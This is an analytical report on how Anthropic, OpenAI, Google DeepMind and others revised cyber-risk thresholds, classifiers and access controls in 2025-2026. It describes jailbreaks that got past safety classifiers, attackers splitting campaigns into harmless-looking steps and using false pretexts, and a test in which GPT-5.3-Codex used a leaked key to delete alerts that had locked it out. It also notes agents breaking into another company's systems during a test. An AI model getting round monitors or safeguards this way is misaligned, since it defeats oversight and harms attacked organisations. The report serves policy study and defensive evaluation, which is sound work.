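| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Often allowed, but a large share blocked |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs or existing malware | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

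Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), even by genuine testers, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". The espionage group got Claude's help in 2025 by claiming to do this work, and that lie should be much less useful on Fable 5. Attackers might still get some scans through by splitting the work into small jobs, but breaking into a system, testing stolen passwords and moving through a network would all count as high-risk, whoever asked. Anthropic does not connect the rule with the campaign, and may have introduced it simply because the model is more capable.

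This hinders honest security professionals. Anthropic also blocks many requests that it believes are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It told Fortune (2026) that at least 95 percent of Fable sessions ran without rerouting, and admitted that some benign requests would be blocked at first. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about hacking, so the share must be much lower for security workers. Anthropic planned to give more of them access to Mythos 5 through a trusted access programme.

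One of the limits also depends on what other companies sell. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but sees a benefit in letting it find the rest, since defenders need to know what to fix. The reasoning is sound, but it implies that Anthropic should loosen this limit whenever a competitor releases a more capable model with weaker safeguards. The ai.rud.is guide says that GLM 5.3, which has no such access restrictions, is already as capable as Mythos 5, but offers no test results to support this.

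### The government steps in

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit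 demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work within the safety margin.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more innocent coding and debugging requests. By Anthropic's account, then, it tightened this safeguard more than the danger required. It did so after outside researchers tested the safeguards and the government acted on the result, not in response to a real attack or a test of the model's hacking ability. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

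The episode also gave the government a role in deciding who gets access. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with it on access for other partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share its threat-intelligence reports with them before publication.

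Another result was a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find the technique. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that exposed the flaw then would have been rated severe, but one that exposed it today would get a zero because every scanner can already find it.

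The Amazon technique would probably score at or near zero on this scale. That is reasonable if other models really could do the same work, but Anthropic was proposing the scale just after a dispute in which it would have helped Anthropic's case. Anthropic was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, which may make it harder for any one company to skew it in its own favour.

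### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic now reports far more about its models' hacking abilities than it did in 2025, but mostly in system cards. In the September 2026 card, it wrote that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The tests included attacks on the Firefox browser and specialised benchmarks for exploiting flaws.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 186-page report has no chapter on cyber misuse. The ai.rud.is guide nevertheless calls offensive cyber "the single heaviest driver of change" in the document, because the subject comes up in the sections on monitoring, data retention and security incidents. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk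 from "very low" to "low", mainly because models had attacked real systems during an outside test. The company therefore formally rates the risk that Claude will attack someone of its own accord, but not the risk that people will use Claude to attack others, although people have already done this many times.

Anthropic also considers hacking ability in its defences against distillation, the training of another model on Claude's outputs. It counts an attempt as successful if it yields around 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the other model at coding, cyber offence or biology. Distillation matters for cyber misuse because the other model would have some of Claude's skill but none of its classifiers. The only misuse of its Fable and Mythos class of models that Anthropic described in its September threat report was one case of illicit distillation.

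### Does a policy without a cyber threshold bind anything?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it "odd, even now, to exclude cyber risks" from the policy. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice Anthropic had to deal with them. He also defended the original purpose of thresholds, settling in advance what a company would do, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the danger does not count.

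Because of this gap, the policy did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, and it did not define how good Fable's safeguards had to be before release. A model's hacking ability also doesn't trigger stronger protection against theft. Anthropic secures its models to its ASL-3 standard because of biological risks, and that standard explicitly doesn't cover attacks by state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights of Mythos 5 could run the model without any classifiers or account bans. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, had tied security controls to its High cyber threshold since 2025.

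Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview, giving up two months of general sales, and then released Fable with safeguards strict enough to annoy paying customers. No rule obliged it to do either. A fixed threshold might have worked less well. The Frontier Model Forum describes cyber thresholds as challenging to set and evaluate, and nearly every hacking skill has a defensive use, so a rule that kept a model from attackers could easily have kept it from the members of Glasswing too. Williams and Freund also note, as Anthropic had before them, that when crossing a threshold triggers very costly measures, a company has an incentive not to admit that a model has crossed it.

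Mowshowitz's view of how companies behave supports both sides. He expects a leading developer to restrict an obviously dangerous model even if it falls short of the written threshold, and to rewrite a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it. If he is right, thresholds matter less than either their defenders or critics suppose. Mythos Preview fits the first prediction, but it is a single case in which the danger was unusually clear and the delay was short. A written rule would matter most when the evidence is ambiguous and a rival is about to release a similar model, but Anthropic's voluntary policy offers no protection in that situation. The compliance framework may offer some, since SB 53 makes it harder to quietly abandon a published commitment, but how much depends on what the framework's cyber tiers require.

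After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic itself made part of the case for a written standard. It complained that without an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, developers cannot tell which findings to deal with first and governments cannot tell when to act. They face the same problem without an agreed measure of the hacking ability that makes a jailbreak dangerous.

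## What did OpenAI change, and what reasons did it give?

Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's safety framework included two cyber thresholds, and in 2026 OpenAI applied both for the first time. It announced the change of approach on 10 December 2025, four weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was now "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cyber capability.

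As evidence, OpenAI cited scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and it expected later models to continue the trend. OpenAI named no attack in its statement, neither Anthropic's case nor any on its own services. Fouad Matin of OpenAI gave a similar reason in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, calling the models' ability to work for long periods "the forcing function". He did not think this was very dangerous yet, because attacks that rely on long trial and error are easier to stop and "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

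Parts of the statement would still fit the espionage campaign. OpenAI described a High model as one that could write working zero-day exploits for well-protected targets, or give real help with "complex, stealthy" break-ins at companies or industrial sites. The framework's own examples of High involve automating attacks. Helping with them is a lower standard, which Claude had arguably met in September 2025. OpenAI did not explain the new wording, and its later system cards kept the framework's definition. The company also expected that misuse "may be viable from any frontier model in the industry", much as Anthropic had guessed in its report.

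### What the capture-the-flag scores measure

OpenAI had described its CTF test three weeks earlier, in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). The test uses public challenges from professional-level competitions, each of which requires the model to chain at least two steps of exploitation. The model gets a Linux computer with common hacking tools. OpenAI runs 16 attempts at each challenge and reports how often the model succeeds at least once in 12. A score of 76 percent therefore means that the model can solve about three-quarters of the challenges if it gets 12 tries at each, not that three-quarters of its attempts succeed.

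Real attackers may not get a dozen tries, because every failure can set off an alarm. OpenAI adds that CTFs do not test whether a model can run a whole campaign, deceive people or adapt to defenders. The company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills, so it used a separate test for each:

| Skill | Test |
|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional CTF challenges |
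| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber range |
| Working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection | CVE-Bench, which counts how often the model exploits real flaws in web applications on a single try |

A model has to do very well on all three evaluations before OpenAI will consider it High. Doing so is not sufficient, because the cyber ranges have no active defenders and CVE-Bench covers only web applications.

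GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet this standard. Its CTF score was below OpenAI's cutoff despite the large improvement, and it made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against rating the model High. It also advised OpenAI to develop harder tests, invest in safeguards faster, and examine whether the framework's two routes to severe harm were the only ones worth testing.

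Irregular, an outside tester formerly called Pattern Labs, found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as good at hacking as GPT-5 or slightly worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. The likely explanation is that Irregular made little use of compaction, a technique by which the model condenses its earlier work so that it can continue after filling its working memory. OpenAI let the model fill that memory up to ten times. Much of the rise from 27 to 76 percent probably reflects the model's ability to work for longer rather than greater skill at each step, which agrees with what Matin told Axios. That ability is still valuable to an attacker, since the espionage group had kept Claude working for hours at a time.

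The December statement also repeated a forecast from the system card, dated 18 November, which predicted that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". The card came five days after Anthropic's announcement, but the research organisation METR had spent two weeks testing the finished model, so the model must have existed by early November.

### The first High ruling

Although OpenAI was planning for models to reach High, it found that its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was still below the threshold. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026.

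OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability as a precaution. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite on X, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's cutoffs on all three tests. Its CTF score, the measure OpenAI had led with in its December statement, was the same as its predecessor's, so it was not the deciding factor in the ruling. The model improved most clearly on the cyber range, completing 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the test locked it out. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log and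 used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model failed that scenario.

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent on it and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102. A difference this small is a fair reason to write "cannot rule out" instead of "has reached".

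In Irregular's tests, the model's success rate at simulated network attacks rose from 68 to 86 percent, but it did slightly worse than its predecessor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage attack. That ability is close to what Anthropic meant by orchestration. But the espionage group had written software that did some of the planning, so a model could fail this test and still do most of the work in a real campaign.

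OpenAI also narrowed one of the obligations that came with the ruling. Before any large-scale internal use of a High model, the framework seemed to require safeguards against the model acting on its own account. OpenAI now called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to cover only High models that can also work autonomously over long periods. In the same document, it admitted that it had no robust test for that ability. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not have been adequate as a formal safeguard. OpenAI made the correction just when the rule first applied to one of its models, though the correction may well be honest.

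### What became of the December measures

OpenAI had announced six kinds of work in December and carried out most of it, though it has published little about the last two:

| Announced in December 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Layered monitoring of users' requests and the model's answers | In operation for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, then extended |
| Trusted access for defenders | Launched in February, later expanded under the name Daybreak |
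| Outside experts trying to defeat the safeguards | 3,526 hours of expert testing for the February release; four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra |
| Aardvark, an AI tool that finds and fixes software flaws, free for some open-source projects | Free to selected projects by February |
| Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group that would start with cybersecurity | Active by September, when OpenAI credited it with advice on biological threats |
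| Joint threat modelling through the Frontier Model Forum | Still on OpenAI's list of continuing work in February |

The monitoring has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides whether they are dangerous. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI found that the second stage flagged 89 percent of the answers it should have, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred false alarms to missed attacks, but it warned that reviewers might take longer to find a real attacker as a result.

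The expert testers got past the second stage with six jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests and another fourteen that worked on most of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78 percent of the requests in OpenAI's test set, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI still released the model, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that it could fix them quickly, and that account monitoring would still catch people who used them.

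Under trusted access, any logged-in user could at first use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced hacking abilities, and only frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity. An attacker could therefore start work before being checked. Requiring verification before any use would have kept many legitimate testers waiting, and OpenAI expected other companies' models to have similar abilities soon.

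The programme then became a set of separate products. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*, when Daybreak launched, verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, for penetration testing, required stronger checks. OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had by then complained that leading models refused too much of their work. A successor, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, followed on 5 November.

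### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI assessed its next models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August 2026 it announced that the model after Sol, Astra, might be Critical, again saying that it could not rule the level out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement.

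OpenAI moved Astra into isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, and could interrupt that work. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

The pause was partial, and work that met the new security requirements could continue. OpenAI had not yet ruled that Astra was Critical, so the framework's requirement to halt development did not apply. OpenAI had separately stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Astra was not involved in that incident.

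On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence was much stronger than for GPT-5.3-Codex, because this time the model had attacked real software. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised the work but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

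OpenAI retired the CTF challenges and CVE-Bench because its models had become too good at them for the tests to be useful. Nine months earlier, it had used the CTF scores to justify its change of approach. Some of the replacements also had problems. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using another it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

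Irregular's results support the Critical ruling less clearly. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It also solved 9 of 10 challenges on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none seven months earlier. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The ruling is partly an extrapolation, because the threshold requires working zero-day exploits for "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's experts demonstrated them on one browser and one operating system. The extrapolation is sensible, since nothing suggests that those two products were unusually weak, and waiting for proof on many critical systems would have defeated the purpose of the threshold.

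### The terms of release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than a month after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of Daybreak organisations would get the model first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and software developers in the following days. The framework allowed a Critical model to be released once OpenAI decided that the safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough. Axios had described Critical more strictly in December, as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly.

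General users and vetted defenders got the same model with very different limits. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed three kinds of security work:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue (vetted defenders) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Lower than for defenders | 100% |

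In February, by contrast, the advanced abilities had been available to any logged-in user by default. Under the September terms, claiming to do security testing, as the espionage group had, would no longer be enough. An attacker would need to pass an identity check or take over a vetted user's account, and OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security. Even for vetted users, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

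Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI had generated the prompts by attacking earlier models. Four private organisations tried and failed to find a jailbreak that got the model to do forbidden work without making it much less capable. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. It is unclear how much the safeguards hinder honest users overall, but OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

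The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed on 22 September, received only a High rating and the previous generation's safeguards. OpenAI released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and its service for developers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

### Where do attackers come into it?

OpenAI did not base any of these rulings on a case of someone misusing its models. Its reasoning draws on real attacks indirectly, through the study of past incidents from which it derived the three skills and through its description of what it wants to prevent.

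In February, OpenAI defined its main concern as sustained campaigns with aims such as espionage or disruption, as distinct from ordinary crime such as phishing or opportunistic ransomware. It concluded that developers should judge the risk by whole campaigns, not single actions. Among the remaining dangers, it listed "mosaic decomposition", in which an attacker splits a campaign into small steps that each look harmless, and it called this risk under-studied. The group behind the espionage campaign in Anthropic's report had used this same method. By September, OpenAI's plans covered attackers who spread their work over several sessions, accounts and products, and its monitors looked at more of the context around high-risk users' requests. OpenAI may have drawn these lessons from Anthropic's report, but it does not credit the report, and a competent security team could have reached them independently.

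OpenAI was more direct in a policy document published on 29 April. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) begins by saying that malicious actors already use AI "to scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". It gives no cases or figures to support this, and the plan it introduces is mostly about getting better tools to defenders.

OpenAI's approach would make sense even if its investigators had caught only attackers doing familiar work faster. The thresholds exist to prepare for unreleased models, whose misuse OpenAI cannot yet observe. It could not have learned what attackers might do with Astra from what they had done with GPT-5. If OpenAI had waited for a serious case, it would also have added the safeguards only after the harm.

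Under OpenAI's framework, faster attacks can also count towards a High ruling, even without new capability. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, and time is one of those bottlenecks. In its February threat model, OpenAI explicitly counted savings in labour, time and cost as help to an attacker. An attack on 30 organisations at once with old techniques could therefore be evidence for a High ruling, but not for a Critical one.

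Because OpenAI relies on tests, outsiders must take much of the evidence from a company with something to sell. Announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it to defenders, and OpenAI offered them a special version within days of its August warning. The Astra ruling is less open to suspicion than the December forecast was, because Irregular confirmed a large improvement with its own tests. OpenAI and Irregular were also reporting the flaws Astra had found to the makers of the affected products, who can judge whether the flaws are real.

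## What did Google and other developers change, separately and together?

Google both investigates attackers and builds the Gemini models that some of them misuse. After the 2025 cases, it reported many changes to Gemini's safeguards but made few changes to its written policy on hacking.

### Accounts, classifiers and Gemini itself

In its November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group followed its descriptions of Gemini misuse with similar notes on countermeasures. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the activity. The investigators passed their findings to Google DeepMind, which then strengthened both the classifiers and Gemini itself so that the model would refuse to help with similar attacks. The report includes no such note for PROMPTSTEAL, which used Alibaba's Qwen instead of Gemini.

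Google had made these changes before Anthropic announced the espionage campaign. It discovered PROMPTFLUX, the malware that tried to rewrite itself with Gemini, in June 2025, and on 5 November it said it had already taken the countermeasures. Google therefore changed its safeguards in response to real attackers it had caught using its own service.

Google has reported the same response ever since. In February, Google (2026) said it had disabled accounts and strengthened its security controls and Gemini models against misuse. In May, Google listed its defences against Gemini abuse as classifiers, protections inside the model and account bans. In September, according to SecurityBrief US, Google disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and again used what it had observed to improve its safety systems.

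It is hard to tell how well this works, because Google's notes do not compare how often Gemini refused such requests before and after a change. OpenAI, by contrast, published the share of dangerous answers its monitor caught.

In November 2025, Google wrote that it had strengthened Gemini against attackers who posed as capture-the-flag players. Some of its later findings give reason to doubt that this protected Gemini against other pretexts. Six months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a group that, while researching flaws in routers and similar devices, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. The Android malware PROMPTSPY had also given Gemini an invented role to get past its filters. These pretexts differ from the competition one, so the earlier fix may have worked without covering them. Google also pointed out that the questions about competitions would have been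 harmless if real competitors had asked them.

Account bans have a different weakness, since attackers can replace their accounts. In May, Google described a China-linked group that had tried to use a public script to register premium accounts automatically, get past bot checks and immediately cancel the accounts. Another group used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Pooling can also hide one user's pattern of requests from a company that monitors each account separately. Google suggested that AI companies look for the network traces such services leave.

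Cancelling a stolen or abused key has also become less effective. PROMPTSPY's operators can send a new Gemini key to copies of the malware already on victims' phones. SecurityBrief US described a break-in in which the attacker turned on AI services in the victim's own cloud account, so a ban would have affected the victim, as with QUIETVAULT.

The clearest change is that Google publishes reports more often. Its November 2025 report updated one from January, ten months earlier. It then published reports in February, May, September and November 2026, two to four months apart. The latest, from Google Threat Intelligence Group, is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The threshold in the title refers to what attackers are doing, not to the capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's safety framework.

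### Google DeepMind's framework and rulings

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, five months after the reports. It did not change the wording of its cyber threshold, which depends on expected harm "at severe scale".

The new version introduced "tracked capability levels", which cover risks of significant but not severe harm. The 2025 espionage campaign would fit that description, since the attackers broke into several organisations but caused nothing close to a catastrophe. But Google DeepMind set tracked levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research and misalignment. It said it might add others as its threat modelling developed.

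Google DeepMind also raised the recommended protection for the weights of a model that reaches the cyber threshold, from security level 2 to "2+". The levels follow a scale by the research organisation RAND. The stricter level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, through measures such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team. Google DeepMind made the same change for weapons and harmful manipulation, so it was probably not a response to hacking in particular.

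Google DeepMind considered state attackers only as possible thieves of the model. In both versions, it acknowledged that they might want a model with strong hacking abilities, but argued that higher security probably did not justify the harm to innovation because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage.

A smaller edit comes closest to applying a lesson from real attacks. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind could update its safeguards and a model's safety case if monitoring after release showed a need. In version 3.1, it specified that this monitoring includes "information about incidents relating to our frontier safety risk domains". The updates are still optional (Google DeepMind "may" make them), and the provision covers only models that have already reached a tracked or critical level, so it would not apply if spies ran a campaign with a Gemini model below the cyber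 threshold. Elsewhere in the framework, Google DeepMind writes more generally that it strives to learn from incidents when it assesses its models.

Google gave little explanation for the new version. In April, Google DeepMind added a short note to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post that had announced version 3.0. According to the note, the tracked levels would help the company "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". Neither the note nor the framework's list of changes mentions an attack. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the update an improvement overall but criticised its thin section on governance and its continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

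The rulings did not change either, at least up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold but stayed below the critical level, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a copy of part of Google's document, records that the newer model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still did not provide enough uplift to reach the critical level. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained that it considers how far a model built into a larger system could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. This is a sensible way to assess the espionage campaign, in which the attackers had built Claude into their own system, but a lower cost would count only if the attacks were also severe enough.

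### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Much less is clear about what the other large developers changed. In February 2026, three months after the reports, the Frontier Model Forum listed the cyber thresholds of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It did not record when each company had adopted or last revised them, so it is unclear whether any of the thresholds had changed since November. None of them refers to a real attack.

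xAI, the developer of the Grok models, does not appear in the Forum's list. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assessed that model's hacking abilities in April 2026 under a framework dated 2025. xAI was thus still using a 2025 framework five months after the reports, but the year alone does not reveal whether it wrote the framework before or after them.

Amazon and Microsoft joined one later effort, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks. That work followed the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, not the 2025 attacks.

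### Two thresholds in common

The developers' most detailed joint statement on the subject is the Forum's report of 13 February 2026, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. It is based on discussions among experts at the Forum's member companies and describes their common practice, but does not bind them. It does not mention the espionage campaign or Google's malware findings.

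The Frontier Model Forum found an "emerging consensus" around two thresholds:

- **Help for non-experts.** A model meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need to carry out sophisticated attacks.
- **Autonomous attack.** A model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish without human intervention.

The reasoning behind the first is that skill has always limited how many people can do serious damage. The second concerns speed and scale, since a fully autonomous system could attack many targets at once and continuously.

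The agreement is loose. Companies use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" for the amount of help that matters, and the Forum admits that they have not settled what these words mean. They also have no common standard for what counts as a well-protected target. Their tests differ too. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cite Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while the only benchmark the Forum lists for Microsoft is SecBench, which tests knowledge of security. Two companies with identical thresholds could therefore judge equally capable models differently.

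The Forum is also inconsistent about autonomy. Its main statement of the second threshold refers to attacks "without human intervention". Later, the report includes attacks that are "fully, or mostly," automated, and then models that can automate or scale up only "portions" of an attack. An attack in which people approve a handful of steps would not meet the strictest version but would easily meet the loosest.

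### From an incident to a ruling

In the Forum's recommended approach, real attacks influence model testing indirectly, through threat models. These are detailed accounts of who might misuse an AI model, how, and with what result. To build one, a developer starts from a severe outcome, perhaps based on a past disaster such as NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack of 2017. The developer then lists the steps an attacker would need to take and looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. Finally, it designs tests of whether the AI model removes those bottlenecks.

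Developers should keep these threat models up to date with threat intelligence, incident reports, security research and their own tests. The Forum warns that attackers adapt AI tools in unexpected ways, and that threat models lose their value unless they are regularly updated with real-world observations.

For the ruling itself, however, the Forum recommends "cumulative evaluation evidence". No single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should combine several evaluations with other sources of evidence. Nobody yet knows which combination is enough. The Forum suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five things:

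1. planning an attack;
2. finding a new zero-day exploit;
3. developing complex malware;
4. gaining further access inside a system;
5. attacking a hardened target on its own.

These two recommendations are compatible, because a developer can use an incident to decide what to test and then use the tests to learn what its model can do. After the espionage campaign, for instance, a developer might test whether several copies of its model, each given a small and harmless-looking task, could together break into a defended network. This would separate the model's contribution from that of the attackers' software, which Anthropic's records could not do.

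This approach is slow because a developer has to understand the incident, build a new test and run it before the case can affect a ruling. In the meantime, the old tests may still produce reassuring results. The Forum allows other sources of evidence, so a developer could treat a well-documented attack as evidence in its own right. But the Forum does not explain how much weight to give such an attack against a low test score.

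Real attacks are more directly relevant to safeguards. The Forum notes that attackers can defeat classifiers by splitting up requests or spreading them across accounts, as the espionage group did. It describes monitoring users' behaviour over time as a remedy, but warns that this is difficult to do without invading privacy or flagging honest researchers. It is similarly cautious about trusted access, because people can fake credentials, change employers or abuse a legitimate job.

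### The missing state attackers

Most frameworks leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum suggests these groups may be less of a concern because they may gain less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms.

The second reason is weak for espionage, since governments routinely spy on one another. The first is more plausible, because skilled hackers do not need a model to explain how to break into a server. But even a skilled team has limited people and hours. If a model does most of the routine work, the same team can attack many more organisations, and this seems to have been the main benefit for the group that Anthropic reported.

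The two common thresholds fit that group poorly. The threshold for non-experts does not describe it, because the operators were skilled enough to build their own attack framework. A novice with the same model but no framework might have achieved very little. A developer could therefore run a careful test with novices, correctly find that its model gave them little help, and miss its value to professionals. Tests of uplift also often use the wrong comparison for such a group. They compare AI with resources such as a search engine, but a state group's alternative to AI is more staff.

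The group only partly met the threshold for autonomous attack. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, which is enough to keep the case below the threshold as strictly worded. But the group was already attacking several targets at once, faster than people could type, and that scale and speed are much of what makes full autonomy dangerous.

People stayed involved in 2025 partly because Claude made mistakes, but a spy agency would have other reasons to keep approving the important steps. A break-in at the wrong ministry could cause a diplomatic crisis, and a careless one could reveal the whole operation. Such a group might never run an attack without human intervention, however capable its model became. A developer that waited for a fully autonomous campaign could therefore wait indefinitely while the number of victims per operator kept rising. The developer would have to test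 whether the model could continue without approval, whether or not attackers let it.

Individual companies' thresholds cover the case to different degrees:

| Company | Closest threshold, in brief | Fit with the 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws | Poor: the attackers were more skilled and relied on familiar techniques |
| Google DeepMind | Adds expected harm at severe scale | Poor: the known damage was much smaller |
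| Meta | Automates the compromise of a well-protected corporate network | Partial: people approved key steps, and the victims' level of protection is unknown |
| Microsoft | Lets a well-resourced expert carry out new strategies against hardened targets | Partial: it describes the right kind of attacker, but the methods were not new |
| OpenAI | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them | Fairly good: one operator could work on many targets, though their level of protection is unknown |

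Anthropic's entry on cyber operations, also in the Forum's list, came closest to describing the campaign, but Anthropic removed the entry from its policy 11 days after the Forum published the list.

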